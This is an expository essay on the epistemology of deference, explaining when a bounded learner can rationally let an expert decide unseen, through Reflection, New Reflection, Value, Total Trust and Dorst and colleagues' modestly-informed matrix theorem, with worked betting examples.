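# Can a bounded learner trust another learner's predictions that it cannot check?

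## What does it mean to trust a prediction one cannot check?

Epistemic deference means relying on someone else's opinions in place of one's own. Patients defer to doctors and farmers defer to weather forecasts, mostly without being able to check what they hear, and philosophers who work on probability have tried to say when this is rational. Logicians and computer scientists have encountered a similar problem, in which a reasoner with time for only part of a calculation must decide how far to rely on the result of a longer one. In both settings, the learner is the person or program that must decide whether to rely on someone or something else, called the expert.

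A bet on rain makes a simple case. It comes from *Local Trust*, an informal essay based on a theory of deference that Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) developed in *Deference Done Better*. Someone is about to offer the learner a bet that wins money if it rains tomorrow and loses money if it doesn't. The learner can decide for itself, or it can let a forecaster, Alice, accept or refuse on its behalf. It has to choose between these before it knows what Alice thinks about the weather. The learner's own probability for rain is 40%, and it believes the following about her:

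| Alice's probability of rain | How often she gives it | Chance of rain when she does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 time in 15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1 time in 3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2 times in 5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1 time in 5 | 0% |

Suppose the bet wins or loses $10. Deciding alone, the learner would refuse it, because it sees a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing. Alice would accept whenever her forecast is 75% or 100%. The learner expects that to happen two times in five, and it puts the chance of rain on those occasions at 75%, which makes the bet worth $5 on average. Letting Alice decide is therefore worth $2 (two-fifths of $5), compared with zero for refusing.

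The learner can do this calculation without seeing Alice's forecast, but it needs its own beliefs about how her forecasts relate to the weather. Those beliefs may be wrong about her real record. The learner also doesn't have to think she is faultless, since she is a little overconfident when she gives 75%.

The setup assumes that Alice uses her own probabilities for the weather to choose whatever is best for the learner, whose money is at stake. Dorst and colleagues compare this to giving someone power of attorney. They propose that deferring to an expert just means preferring, for any decision, that the expert's opinions settle it. This definition suits an unseen forecast well because a learner that never finds out what Alice thinks can still let her decide, even though it can't copy her opinion.

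### Probabilities, estimates and "the expert"

A probability here is a degree of belief, which can be interpreted as a price. For example, a learner that gives rain a probability of 40% will buy or sell, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this interpretation throughout.

Many predictions concern amounts, such as how much rain will fall. For these the learner needs an estimate, which is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. If the learner gives a 60% probability to no rain, 30% to 10 millimetres and 10% to 30 millimetres, its estimate is 6 millimetres, even though it is sure that exactly 6 millimetres won't fall. The probability of an event is also an estimate, of a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

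Dorst and colleagues write π for the learner's own probabilities and P for the expert's. The two letters work differently. π names one particular set of numbers, which the learner knows. P is short for a description, "the expert's probabilities, whatever they are", and a learner can understand the description without knowing what fits it, much as one can talk about the winner of the next election without knowing who that will be. So the learner can have opinions about P. Going by the table, it gives probability 1/3 to Alice's forecast being 75%, and its estimate of her forecast is just under 42%. (That this differs from its own 40% is no mistake. What Alice will say about rain and whether it will rain are different matters.)

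The description can also pick out something other than a person. Dorst and colleagues say an expert could be the best-informed person in a room, the objective chances of events, or the opinions that a learner's own evidence supports, even if the learner fails to work them out.

### Three obstacles to checking

A learner can check a forecast by looking at the number, redoing the calculation, or waiting for the outcome. Any of these can be impossible, and the consequences depend on which one is.

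Sometimes the learner never sees the estimate, as in Alice's case above. It then cannot correct her forecast and can only accept or reject her decisions. If it could see her forecast of 75%, it would settle on 70% and bet accordingly, which it would consider better than letting her bet on 75%.

Sometimes the learner sees the estimate but cannot repeat the computation behind it. When the US National Weather Service gives a 70% chance of rain, hardly anyone who reads the figure can reproduce it, because it rests on meteorological models and large amounts of data that the reader lacks. A learner that sees the figure can correct it if it knows of a reason to, but it cannot tell from the figure whether the Service ran its models properly that morning.

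A rain forecast can be checked the next day, though one dry day does not refute a forecast of 70%, which allows for dry days three times in ten. A long run of forecasts can test calibration, meaning whether about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Other predictions are never settled. No one will find out how a patient would have fared under a treatment she did not take. Some mathematical sentences can be neither proved nor refuted from a given set of axioms, so a learner that waits for a proof from those axioms will wait forever.

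One response is to refuse to assign probabilities to claims one cannot check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the statistician Bruno de Finetti suggested in 1970 that one restrict the possibilities to observable ones that a finite procedure can verify. This would remove the obstacle, but it would also rule out theoretical claims that no such procedure can verify, including some for which a learner would most like an expert's help. Garrabrant and colleagues are more permissive. They want a good reasoner to have opinions about unproved sentences too, as long as it avoids extreme confidence without proof.

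The obstacles can occur separately or together. Alice's forecast is hidden, but tomorrow's weather will show whether her decision was a good one. In the opposite case, an expert publishes an estimate of something that no one will ever observe. A learner that faces all the obstacles has very little evidence beyond what it knows about the expert.

### Private estimates and estimates too long to compute

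A learner may be unable to check an estimate because it lacks information or because it hasn't had time to do the computation. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difference with an observer who knows exactly what program a computer runs but doesn't know its output. The computer's input might depend on a coin toss that the observer didn't see, and no amount of thought will reveal how the coin fell. Or the program might work out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, which the observer could also do with more time and no new information about the world.

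Alice's forecast could be hidden from the learner in two ways. It could be private, sealed in an envelope, so that the learner has to open the envelope or ask her. Or Alice could be a program whose code and weather data the learner has in full. Nothing about her forecast is then secret, but the learner still can't find out what it is before the bet closes tonight, because the program takes a week to run.

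The two kinds usually occur together in practice. Standard probability theory can represent only the private kind because of what it assumes about the learner, even though the learner is ignorant in both cases.

### Bounded learners

A bounded learner is one that cannot carry out every computation that bears on its decision. The term goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who wanted a theory of rational behaviour "compatible with the access to information and the computational capacities" that real organisms have. A bounded learner can therefore be uncertain about mathematics, which is the important consequence for trust.

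No one has proved or refuted the claim that the 10^100th digit of π is a 9, because the digit lies far beyond any that people have calculated. A sensible learner gives the claim a probability of about 10%, because there are ten possible digits and no reason to favour one. Garrabrant and colleagues say they would be suspicious of anyone who was almost sure of a 9 without a reason.

Yet the laws of probability rule out the sensible answer of 10%. If one claim logically implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the digit is a 9. Then the claim that it is a 9 is a mathematical truth, and a mathematical truth follows from any claim, including 1 + 1 = 2. So a learner that obeys the laws must be at least as sure that the digit is a 9 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 9, the learner must be certain of that for the same reason. This argument assumes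 that the learner knows everything that follows from what it knows, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

In a 1967 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that a person who must bet money on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could be amended to allow for the cost of thinking, but suspected that this would lead to paradox.

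In 1983 I. J. Good, another statistician, offered a way around the difficulty that bears directly on experts. He supposed an accomplice who knows the digit but doesn't reveal it. The learner cannot coherently doubt the digit itself, but it can coherently doubt what the accomplice knows, so it can assign its 10% to a claim about the accomplice's knowledge.

An expert seems able to serve as this sort of accomplice, and the trick works as long as the expert's answer is private. It fails when the learner has the expert's program and data, because what the program will print is then a mathematical fact, like the digit itself, and a logically omniscient learner would already know it. Dorst and colleagues' framework represents doubt about the expert as a set of possible worlds in which the expert may have different opinions. If the learner has the program, only one forecast is logically consistent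 with what it knows, so the framework cannot represent its doubt. A theory of trust for bounded learners therefore needs more than the standard laws.

### Modest experts

An expert is modest, in the sense Dorst and colleagues use, if she is less than certain that her own opinions are the ones worth deferring to. Suppose the learner has resolved to defer to whichever of two colleagues, Alice and Carol, is the better judge of the local weather. Alice predicts a 70% chance of rain. She is modest because she also thinks there is a 20% chance that Carol is the better judge.

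Modesty differs from giving cautious forecasts, because a forecaster can be certain that no one knows the weather better and still put the chance of rain at 50%. It also differs from boundedness, because Alice would still have doubts about Carol if she had unlimited computing time.

Evidence can be modest too. Dorst and colleagues give an example with two possibilities, a and b. If a is true, the evidence supports being 70% confident of a; if b is true, it supports being only 40% confident of a. When a is true, someone who responds perfectly to the evidence will be 70% confident of a and 30% confident of b. They will therefore be 30% confident that the right level of confidence in a is 40%.

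Alice's doubts aren't clearly a reason for a learner to trust her less, since her 70% may already take Carol's opinion into account. But they do create a problem for the simplest rule for using an expert, which is to adopt the expert's opinions unchanged. A learner that assumes Alice is the better judge is certain of something that Alice herself considers only 80% likely.

### Trust on some questions and not others

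Few experts are worth following on every question. Dorst and colleagues observe that we defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. They call trust on every question global trust, and trust on certain questions local trust. A learner locally trusts Alice about rain if the learner would let her make any decision whose outcome depends only on whether it rains.

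An expert can be confident about predictions outside its competence. *Local Trust* gives the example of a National Weather Service that starts forecasting Nvidia's share price ten years from now. Even if the Service were completely sure of itself, it would still be sensible to use its rain forecasts and ignore its share-price forecasts.

An otherwise good expert may be a poor guide to their own reliability. The discussion under *Local Trust* includes a case where the learner starts at 50% for rain and Alice will give either 60% or 40%. The learner believes that it will certainly rain if she gives 60% and certainly stay dry if she gives 40%. The learner therefore trusts her about the rain, and would much rather bet on her probabilities than on its own. But it doesn't trust her about how good she is at predicting rain, because it thinks she is massively underconfident.

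### Three questions about relying on an expert

The general problem comes down to three questions. One is whether it is ever rational to let an unseen expert decide. It was rational in the even-money bet, but that was a single wager. The learner may not know in advance what wager it will face, and a forecaster who is helpful at some odds could be harmful at others. Dorst and colleagues' answer depends on a condition they call Total Trust, which concerns what the learner should think on hearing only that the expert's estimate is high.

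Another question is what the expert's opinions must be like for the learner to be justified in expecting any benefit from them. Being well informed is not enough. If an expert's opinions reliably leaned away from the truth, a learner that could see them could benefit by doing the opposite, but the same learner would lose bet after bet if it handed over its decisions without seeing the opinions.

The remaining question concerns a particular expert, the learner's own later self. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list self-trust as one mark of good reasoning, meaning that someone working on a hard problem should expect her later beliefs about it to be more accurate than her present ones. They also describe a kind of bounded reasoner, the logical inductor, that trusts itself in this way. A later self is in some ways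 much like Alice, because the learner cannot yet see its estimates, and they may rest on computations that the learner cannot yet perform.

But the learner's later self is also an expert that the learner knows an unusual amount about. If all goes well, the later self will remember the evidence the learner has now, reason by the same methods and want much the same things. (Even so, Dorst and colleagues point out that people defer to their future selves about how busy they will be next month, but not about how much they should work today.) A different learner may have other evidence, methods and aims. A proof that a learner can trust itself may or may not bear on trusting another learner, depending on which of the similarities between the learner and its later self the proof uses.

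## When is it rational to let an unseen expert decide?

Letting Alice decide was worth $2 on one bet about rain. A learner that doesn't yet know what choice it will face needs a condition on its beliefs about the expert that makes delegation a good idea for every choice. Philosophers first looked for this condition in rules about how to respond to learning an expert's opinions. The best-known rule turned out to be too strong, and its usual replacement too weak.

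Dorst and colleagues give a small example of a modest expert who is still worth following. There are two possibilities, a and b, and the learner gives each 50%. The expert's probability for a is 90% if a is true and 20% if b is true.

Suppose "the expert" is whichever of two colleagues, Ana and Bea, is the better judge. In possibility a the expert is Ana, and in possibility b it is Bea. Ana is 90% sure that she is the expert. Bea is 80% sure that she herself is, so she gives Ana 20%. Both women are modest, since neither is certain that she is the expert. The learner knows both women's probabilities but not which woman is the expert, so it doesn't know whether the expert's probability for a is 90% or 20%.

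### Reflection rules out modest experts

Under Reflection, a learner that finds out the expert's probabilities adopts them exactly. In symbols,

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q), for every claim q,

where ρ is any particular set of probabilities that the expert might turn out to have, and the bar means "given that". The rule works well for a roulette wheel. Someone who learns that the chance of red is 18/37 should be 18/37 confident of red.

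But no learner can satisfy Reflection while leaving open that the expert is modest. Suppose the expert's probabilities might be ρ, where ρ is modest, and let q be the claim that the expert's probabilities are ρ. The learner's probability for q given q is 1, as it is for any claim given itself. But ρ(q) is below 1, because someone with modest probabilities is not certain that they are the expert's. Reflection requires these two numbers to be equal, so it fails.

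In the example, a learner that finds out the expert assigns probability 0.9 to a can infer that the expert is Ana, and therefore that a is true. Its own probability for a should then be 1, but Reflection would require 0.9.

The gap can be much larger. In *Evidence*, Dorst describes a panel of two people. Imani is certain that she is the expert, and the other member is 50% confident that Imani is. If the learner hears that the expert is 50% confident that Imani is the expert, then under Reflection it would adopt 50% too. But Imani is certain, so the expert must be the other member, and the right probability is 0.

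### New Reflection allows too much

The philosophers Ned Hall, David Lewis and Adam Elga trace this failure to a difference in information. A learner that finds out the expert is Ana knows something that Ana doesn't. It shouldn't copy the opinion she formed without that knowledge. It should adopt the opinion she would have if she knew it as well. This gives New Reflection:

π(q | P = ρ) = ρ(q | P = ρ).

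If Ana found out that she was the better judge, she would be certain of a, and so would the learner. So New Reflection is compatible with modesty. When the expert is sure to be immodest, New Reflection is equivalent to Reflection, because she has nothing to find out.

But New Reflection is also compatible with an expert whom nobody should put in charge. If each colleague is instead 80% sure that the *other* one is the better judge, the expert gives only 0.2 to whichever possibility is actual. Dorst and colleagues call such an expert an anti-expert. The learner, still at 50/50, satisfies New Reflection because it would become certain of a on learning that the expert's opinions are Ana's, and so would Ana if she learned the same thing.

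Suppose someone then offers a choice between betting $1 on a and betting $1 on b, at even odds. The anti-expert always bets on whichever is false. A learner that lets her choose is certain to lose $1, but if it picked either bet itself, its expected value would be zero.

This formal case matters even if no real expert is like it, because P could also stand for a fool's opinions, and a complete theory of deference should explain why the learner doesn't defer to those. Dorst and colleagues accept that some kinds of expert, perhaps including the objective chances of events, may be unable to have opinions like those in this case.

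Requiring the learner's probability to equal its estimate of the expert's probability doesn't help. The anti-expert passes this test because the average of 0.2 and 0.8 is 0.5. The original Ana and Bea, who are worth following, fail it because the average of 0.9 and 0.2 is 0.55.

New Reflection is a sensible rule for a learner that can see the expert's opinions. But it places almost no limits on what the learner thinks of those opinions before correcting them. An expert who decides unseen acts on the uncorrected opinions, including any mistakes the learner would have fixed.

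### Value: a condition on decisions

Dorst and colleagues therefore start from decisions. In their framework, a decision problem is a finite list of options, each of which pays some amount in each possible world. The expert picks the option with the highest expected payoff according to her own probabilities, with payoffs measured by what the learner wants. Call this policy S. It may select different options in different worlds, because the expert's opinions may differ between them. Writing E_π for the learner's estimate, Value is the condition that

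E_π(S) ≥ E_π(O), for every decision problem and every option O in it.

In other words, there is no list of options from which the learner expects to do better by choosing for itself.

The anti-expert fails this condition, as the $1 bets show. The original Ana and Bea satisfy it. The expert always assigns the actual possibility a higher probability than the learner's 50%, so whenever her choice differs from the learner's, hers pays at least as much in the actual world.

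Value is weaker than Reflection and stronger than New Reflection. A learner that satisfies Reflection would agree with each of the expert's choices if it found out her opinions, so it has no reason to object to those choices in advance. (If the expert is sure to be immodest, Value and Reflection are equivalent.)

To see why Value implies New Reflection, suppose New Reflection fails. For example, on learning the expert's exact opinions, the learner would give q 60%, while the expert, on learning the same thing, would give it 70%. Someone can then offer a ticket that costs 65 cents and pays $1 if q is true, with a full refund if the expert's opinions turn out to be different from those. The expert would buy the ticket for the learner, who expects to lose money on it.

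### What it costs not to see the estimate

Value compares delegating to the expert with deciding without knowing the expert's opinion. A learner might also be able to see the expert's estimate and then decide for itself. To compare these three options, we return to the original Ana and Bea and consider a ticket that costs t dollars and pays $1 if a is true.

- If the learner decides alone, it buys when t is below 0.5 and expects to gain 0.5 − t. At higher prices it refuses and gains nothing.
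- If it delegates unseen, the expert buys when her probability for a is above t. For prices between 0.2 and 0.9 she buys only if a is true, so the expected gain is (1 − t)/2. Below 0.2 she buys in either case, for an expected gain of 0.5 − t. Above 0.9 she never buys.
- If it sees the estimate first, either number reveals which possibility is actual. The learner buys exactly when a is true and expects to gain (1 − t)/2 at every price below $1.

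| Price of ticket | Deciding alone | Delegating unseen | Seeing the estimate first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.45 |
| $0.40 | $0.10 | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| $0.60 | $0 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| $0.95 | $0 | $0 | $0.025 |

At 60 cents the learner loses nothing by not seeing the estimate, because Bea makes the same choice the learner would have made after seeing it. At 95 cents Bea refuses to buy even when a is true, because she is only 90% sure of it. A learner that saw her estimate of 0.9 would know that a was true and would buy the ticket for a certain profit of 5 cents. That happens half the time, so seeing the estimate is worth 2.5 cents on average. Not seeing the estimate costs the most, nearly 10 cents on average, at prices just under 20 cents, because Bea still buys a ticket that an informed learner would know was worthless.

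Hiding the expert's estimate therefore hurts the learner only if seeing it would lead the learner to overrule her. A learner that satisfies Reflection would never overrule her, because it would adopt all her opinions once it saw them. If Reflection fails for some claim, the expert's probability for that claim differs from the one the learner would hold after seeing her opinions. If a bet on the claim is priced between those two probabilities, seeing her opinions is worth more to the learner than delegating. Reflection is thus too strong as a test of whether to delegate, but it does identify the cases in which hiding the expert's opinions does no harm.

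The cost is much larger with the anti-expert. At 60 cents she buys only when b is true, so a learner that delegates to her loses 30 cents on average. A learner that saw her estimates could expect to gain 20 cents.

Value also doesn't protect the learner from someone else who can see the expert's estimate. Suppose a seller knows what Ana and Bea think and always charges the most that the expert would pay, which is 90 cents if she gives 0.9 and 20 cents if she gives 0.2. The learner makes 10 cents if a is true and loses 20 cents if b is true, so it loses 5 cents on average even though it satisfies Value.

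This is consistent because Value only covers lists of options that stay the same whatever the expert thinks, and here the offer changes with her opinion. Timothy Williamson and Nilanjan Das have shown that modest opinions are often open to such losses. Dorst and colleagues doubt that the losses prove anyone irrational, but say the question needs more discussion. Either way, a learner that delegates because of Value should make sure that the terms on offer don't depend on an estimate it can't see.

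When the options are fixed, Value fully protects the learner against a certain loss. Suppose the expert is the learner's own later self, and the learner now expects some option to do better than whatever its later self would choose. A bookmaker can sell the learner a contract that pays the difference, minus a small fee. The bookmaker then offers the later self the reverse contract, which it accepts because it prefers its own choice. The two contracts cancel out, so the learner is certain to lose the fee. Dorst and colleagues prove that a bookmaker can do this whenever Value fails, and never when it holds.

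### Total Trust: a condition on estimates

Value is awkward to apply because it covers every possible decision. Total Trust turns it into a condition on the learner's estimates:

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t.

Here E(X) is the expert's estimate of X, whatever it is. If the learner finds out only that this estimate is at least t, its own estimate of X must also be at least t. Applying the condition to −X shows that the same holds for "at most".

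Let X be $10 if a is true and nothing if b is. The expert's estimate of X is then either $9 or $2, whether she is Ana or Bea. Given that it is at least $9, the learner's estimate is $10. Given that it is at least $2, the learner has learned nothing new, so its estimate stays at $5. In both cases, the learner's estimate is above the threshold, which is $9 in the first case and $2 in the second.

Dorst explains why a threshold works where an exact number doesn't. Bea's probability for a is 0.2. If she learned that the expert's was also 0.2, she would know that it was the lower of the two possible values, which is evidence against a, and she would drop to 0. Learning that the expert's probability is *at least* some number can only rule out lower values, so it never counts against the claim as long as the expert's probability tends to be higher when the claim is true.

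Combining an "at least" condition with an "at most" condition does not recover Reflection. For example, Total Trust allows the learner's probability for a to be 1 given that the expert's is at least 0.85, and 0.5 given that the expert's is at most 0.95. But given that the expert's probability is between 0.85 and 0.95, the learner's is then 1, which is outside that range.

It also would not make sense to require the learner to share every feature of the expert's opinions. Suppose the learner is sure the expert knows whether it will rain but does not know her answer. It knows that her probability of rain is either 0 or 1, yet it can sensibly keep its own at 40%, for reasons unrelated to modesty.

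### Why Total Trust and Value are equivalent

Dorst and colleagues prove that a learner satisfies Value exactly when it satisfies Total Trust. The easiest part to show is that Value fails if Total Trust does. Suppose the learner's estimate of X is only $8 given that the expert's estimate is at least $10. The expert must choose for the learner between X and a fixed payment just under $10, close enough that none of her possible estimates falls in between. She will take X exactly when her estimate is at least $10, and on those occasions the learner expects only $8 from it. The learner therefore expects to do better by taking the fixed payment every time, so Value fails.

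The other direction takes more work. Suppose Value fails, so that the learner expects some option to do better than the expert's choice. Then at least one of the opinions the expert might have must agree. Otherwise the learner would be certain that the expert's estimate of the option's advantage was zero or less, while its own was above zero, and Total Trust would already fail. (It may seem odd for an expert to think that an option beats the expert's choice. But Ana can doubt the expert's choice because she thinks the expert might be Bea.)

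Let m be the largest expected advantage that any option has over the expert's choice, across all the options and all the opinions the expert might have. If the expert expects an option to have an advantage of m, she must consider it the best option, since a better one would have an even larger expected advantage. So she chooses it, and its actual advantage over her choice is zero. Given that the expert's estimate of the advantage is at least m, the learner's estimate must therefore be zero, and Total Trust fails. This sketch leaves out ties between options, which take up much of the full proof.

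### Trusting an expert on every claim is not enough

Total Trust covers every quantity, including complicated gambles. It would be simpler if the learner only had to consider claims that are either true or false. Dorst had earlier proposed a condition of this kind, called Simple Trust:

π(q | P(q) ≥ t) ≥ t.

He also proposed a stronger version, called Trust, which applies the same idea to the expert's conditional probabilities, such as her probability for q given p. He showed that Value implies Trust and conjectured that the reverse was true as well. Brooke Husic and Branden Fitelson, two of the co-authors of *Deference Done Better*, found a counterexample by computer. It has three possible worlds:

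| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's probabilities | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Expert's probabilities, if world 1 is actual | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Expert's probabilities, if world 2 is actual | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Expert's probabilities, if world 3 is actual | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Payoff of a gamble | 29 | −3 | −13 |

This expert looks very good. She gives the actual world a higher probability than the learner does, whichever world that is, and the learner trusts her on every claim. For example, if the learner finds out that her probability for world 1 is at least 0.30, it can rule out world 2, and its probability for world 1 rises from 0.17 to about 0.39.

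But Total Trust fails at a threshold of zero for the gamble in the last row, which the learner can take or refuse. The expert's estimate of its payoff is 6.9, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on which world is actual, so she always takes it. The learner's estimate is −0.26, so it would rather refuse. The learner already knows that the expert will take the gamble, so finding out that she does gives it no reason to change its mind.

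Dorst and colleagues explain the gap with a picture. With three worlds, each possible set of probabilities is a point in a triangle that has one corner for each world. Each question about whether someone's estimate reaches a threshold is a straight line across the triangle, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. Questions about the probabilities of claims give only lines parallel to a side. Conditional probabilities add lines through a corner, and estimates of arbitrary quantities give every straight line. In the counterexample, the line for the gamble separates the learner from all three of the expert's possible opinions, and it isn't one of the lines that Trust covers.

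### Expecting the expert to be more accurate

A simpler reason people often give for relying on an expert is that her estimates will probably be closer to the truth than their own. Total Trust is also equivalent to a version of this reason, but the equivalence depends on how one measures closeness.

A score here is a penalty for inaccuracy, calculated once the true value is known. A score for a quantity X is strictly proper if anyone whose estimate of X is e expects a smaller penalty for reporting e than for reporting any other fixed number. Squared error is strictly proper. For example, a learner that thinks rain is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 0.7 and 0.30 if it reports 1. Absolute error is not strictly proper, because the same learner expects a penalty of 0.42 if it reports 0.7 and only 0.30 if it reports 1, so it does better by exaggerating.

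Dorst and colleagues prove that a learner totally trusts an expert about a quantity exactly when it expects the expert's estimate to be at least as accurate as its own on every strictly proper score. With Ana and Bea, for instance, the learner's expected squared error about a is 0.25, and the expert's is 0.025.

Their proof partly builds on a result by the statistician Mark Schervish that helps explain why accuracy and decisions are closely connected. Suppose again that tickets pay $1 if a claim is true. If the claim is true, a learner that gives it probability x refuses tickets at every price t between x and 1, missing a gain of 1 − t each time. If the claim is false, the learner buys at every price t below x and loses t each time. Adding up these losses over all prices gives a strictly proper score, and giving some prices more weight than others gives a different one. Equal weights give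 half the squared error. In the example, delegating instead of deciding alone gains an average of $0.1125 over all prices from zero to $1, which is half the 0.225 reduction in squared error.

A single score isn't enough to justify letting the expert decide, because it averages over prices, and large gains at some prices can hide losses at others. Dorst and colleagues describe a learner that gives three worlds probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The expert's probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0 in worlds 1 and 2, and the same as the learner's in world 3. For every claim about which world is actual, the learner expects the expert's squared error to be no higher than its own, and it expects her error to be lower for the claims about world 1 and world 3. But the learner thinks world 1 is only 80% likely when the expert gives it a probability of 0.9. If a ticket that pays $1 in world 1 costs 85 cents,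 she will then buy it, and the learner expects to lose 5 cents.

Some philosophers, including James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew, have argued that squared error is the only reasonable measure of accuracy. If they are right, a learner can expect an expert to be more accurate and still have good reason not to let the expert decide. Dorst and colleagues see this as some support for allowing many measures of accuracy, since it is natural to think that people let experts decide because they expect the experts to be more accurate.

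The scores must also cover estimates of amounts. Benjamin Levinstein had shown that scores for claims alone lead only to Simple Trust. In the earlier three-world counterexample, the learner expects the expert to be more accurate on every claim under any strictly proper score. But if the score for the gamble mainly penalises being on the wrong side of zero, the learner expects a penalty of 1.082 for itself and 1.107 for the expert.

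All of these scores grade one estimate at a time. Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, proves a similar result for scores that grade all of someone's opinions together. He uses a family of scores designed by the philosopher Jason Konek. These scores treat a person as accepting every possible gamble whose expected payoff is at least zero. The person makes an error by accepting a gamble that loses money or rejecting one that wouldn't have. The penalty is the total amount lost or forgone through these errors, with some gambles weighted more than others. A gamble and its reverse must have the same weight, and every region of similar gambles must have some weight, though no single gamble can have any.

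Molinari shows that Total Trust holds exactly when the learner expects the expert to be at least as accurate as itself on every score of this kind. The learner and the expert incur the same penalty when they make the same decision, so only the gambles on which they disagree matter. If Total Trust holds, the learner expects the expert's decisions on those gambles to be at least as good as its own. If Total Trust fails for one gamble, it also fails for a region of nearby gambles, and the learner expects to be more accurate than the expert on a score that puts most of its weight on that region and its reverse.

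Molinari says that the result shouldn't be hard to derive from the earlier theorem, but he gives a more direct proof. Like Dorst and colleagues, he assumes finitely many possible worlds. This guarantees that a small enough improvement to a gamble won't change the set of worlds in which the expert accepts it. With infinitely many worlds, her estimates could get arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it, and that step of the proof would fail.

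## What must the expert's opinions be like?

Total Trust covers every quantity and every threshold, so a learner could never check it case by case. Dorst and colleagues give a much easier test that depends only on the opinions the expert might have. To use it, the learner must first write down its model of the expert.

### The expert as a matrix

The model has a matrix with one row for each possible world it includes. The row contains the probabilities the expert would have if that world were actual. Here are the matrices for the expert who is either Ana or Bea and for the anti-expert, with the probability of a first and b second in each row.

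| Actual world | Ana or Bea | Anti-expert |
|---|---|---|
| a | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| b | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.2) |

The learner knows the whole matrix but not which world is actual. A claim about the expert corresponds to the set of worlds where it is true, so each row also gives probabilities for claims about the expert. An expert is modest in a world if her row for that world assigns positive probability to a world with a different row.

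The learner's own probabilities, π, form a separate row outside the matrix. The matrix can have any finite number of worlds. It doesn't record where the expert's opinions come from, so its rows may reflect different evidence, methods or people.

### What the theorem requires

The test is Theorem 4.1 of *Deference Done Better*. A candidate is any set of opinions that the learner thinks might be the expert's. Each candidate P_i has an informed version, which is what those opinions would become on learning that they are the expert's:

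P̂_i = P_i( · | P = P_i).

Ana's informed version is (1, 0), or certainty of a. The theorem says that the learner totally trusts the expert if and only if two things are true:

- Every candidate is "modestly informed", meaning that P_i = λ_ii P̂_i + Σ λ_ij P_j, where the sum covers the other candidates that P_i leaves open.
- π is a mixture of the candidates.

A mixture is a weighted average whose weights are at least zero and add up to 1. The λs are weights of this kind.

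Ana passes, because (0.9, 0.1) is 0.875 of (1, 0) plus 0.125 of (0.2, 0.8). Bea passes too, with 7/9 of (0, 1) and 2/9 of (0.9, 0.1). The learner's (0.5, 0.5) is 3/7 of Ana's opinions plus 4/7 of Bea's. (The weights are not probabilities. Ana's probability that Bea is the expert is 0.1, not 0.125.)

The anti-expert fails because her opinions in world a, (0.2, 0.8), are not a mixture of her informed version there, (1, 0), and the only other candidate, (0.8, 0.2). Every mixture of those two assigns at least 0.8 to world a, and she assigns it 0.2. She does meet the second requirement, since the learner's 50/50 is a mixture of her two rows, so that requirement isn't enough by itself.

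With two worlds, the first requirement means that the expert's probability for a must be at least as high when a is true as when it is false. The second requirement limits which learners should delegate. For Ana and Bea, the learner's probability for a must be between 20% and 90%. A learner that is 95% sure of a would buy a ticket worth $1 if a is true for 92 cents, expecting to gain 3 cents. Neither Ana nor Bea would buy it, so this learner expects to do better on its own.

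### Why the mixture matters

The first requirement is more demanding with three worlds. Dorst and colleagues compare two experts whose opinions differ only slightly, and only in world 2:

| Actual world | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8/16, 4/16, 4/16) | (8/16, 4/16, 4/16) |
| 2 | (5/16, 8/16, 3/16) | (6/16, 8/16, 2/16) |
| 3 | (4/16, 4/16, 8/16) | (4/16, 4/16, 8/16) |

Both experts look good because they always give the actual world 50% and every other world less. A learner that gives each world a probability of one-third totally trusts the first expert. That expert's row for world 2 is a weighted average of certainty in world 2 (weight 1/3), her row for world 1 (7/12) and her row for world 3 (1/12). The same average for the second expert would need a weight of −1/6 on her row for world 3. Weights can't be negative, so no learner totally trusts her.

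The problem appears with a gamble that pays $5 in world 1, loses $1 in world 2 and loses $10 in world 3. In worlds 1 and 3, the second expert expects to lose money on it, so she declines. In world 2, she expects to gain 12.5 cents, so she accepts and loses $1.

Whenever a candidate is not modestly informed, there is a gamble like this. In the triangle of probabilities over three worlds, the mixtures of several points fill the smallest straight-sided shape that contains them. If a candidate lies outside the shape formed by its informed version and the other candidates, a straight line can separate it from them. That line corresponds to a gamble that the expert would accept only if she had that candidate's opinions. A learner that hears she has accepted it therefore knows exactly what her opinions are. The learner then agrees with the informed version, which lies on the other side of the line,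 so it would refuse the gamble.

To see why the two requirements are enough, suppose they hold but the learner still expects some option to beat the expert's choice. Then at least one candidate expects this too. Take the candidate that expects the largest advantage, m. As in the earlier proof, that option must be the one the candidate would choose, so its informed version expects no advantage. The candidate's own estimate is a mixture of the informed version's estimate and estimates from other candidates, none of which is above m. The result is below m, which is a contradiction. (The full proof also has to handle several candidates that tie at m.)

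Reflection fails for modest experts because it leaves out the informed version. It would require Ana's opinions to be an average of her own and Bea's, weighted by how likely she thinks each of them is to be the expert. Her probability for a would then be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.83, instead of 0.9. If she moved to 0.83, the same calculation would give a still lower number. New Reflection is too permissive because it replaces every candidate in the average with its informed version. The informed versions of Ana and Bea are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and any opinion, including the anti-expert's, is a mixture of these.

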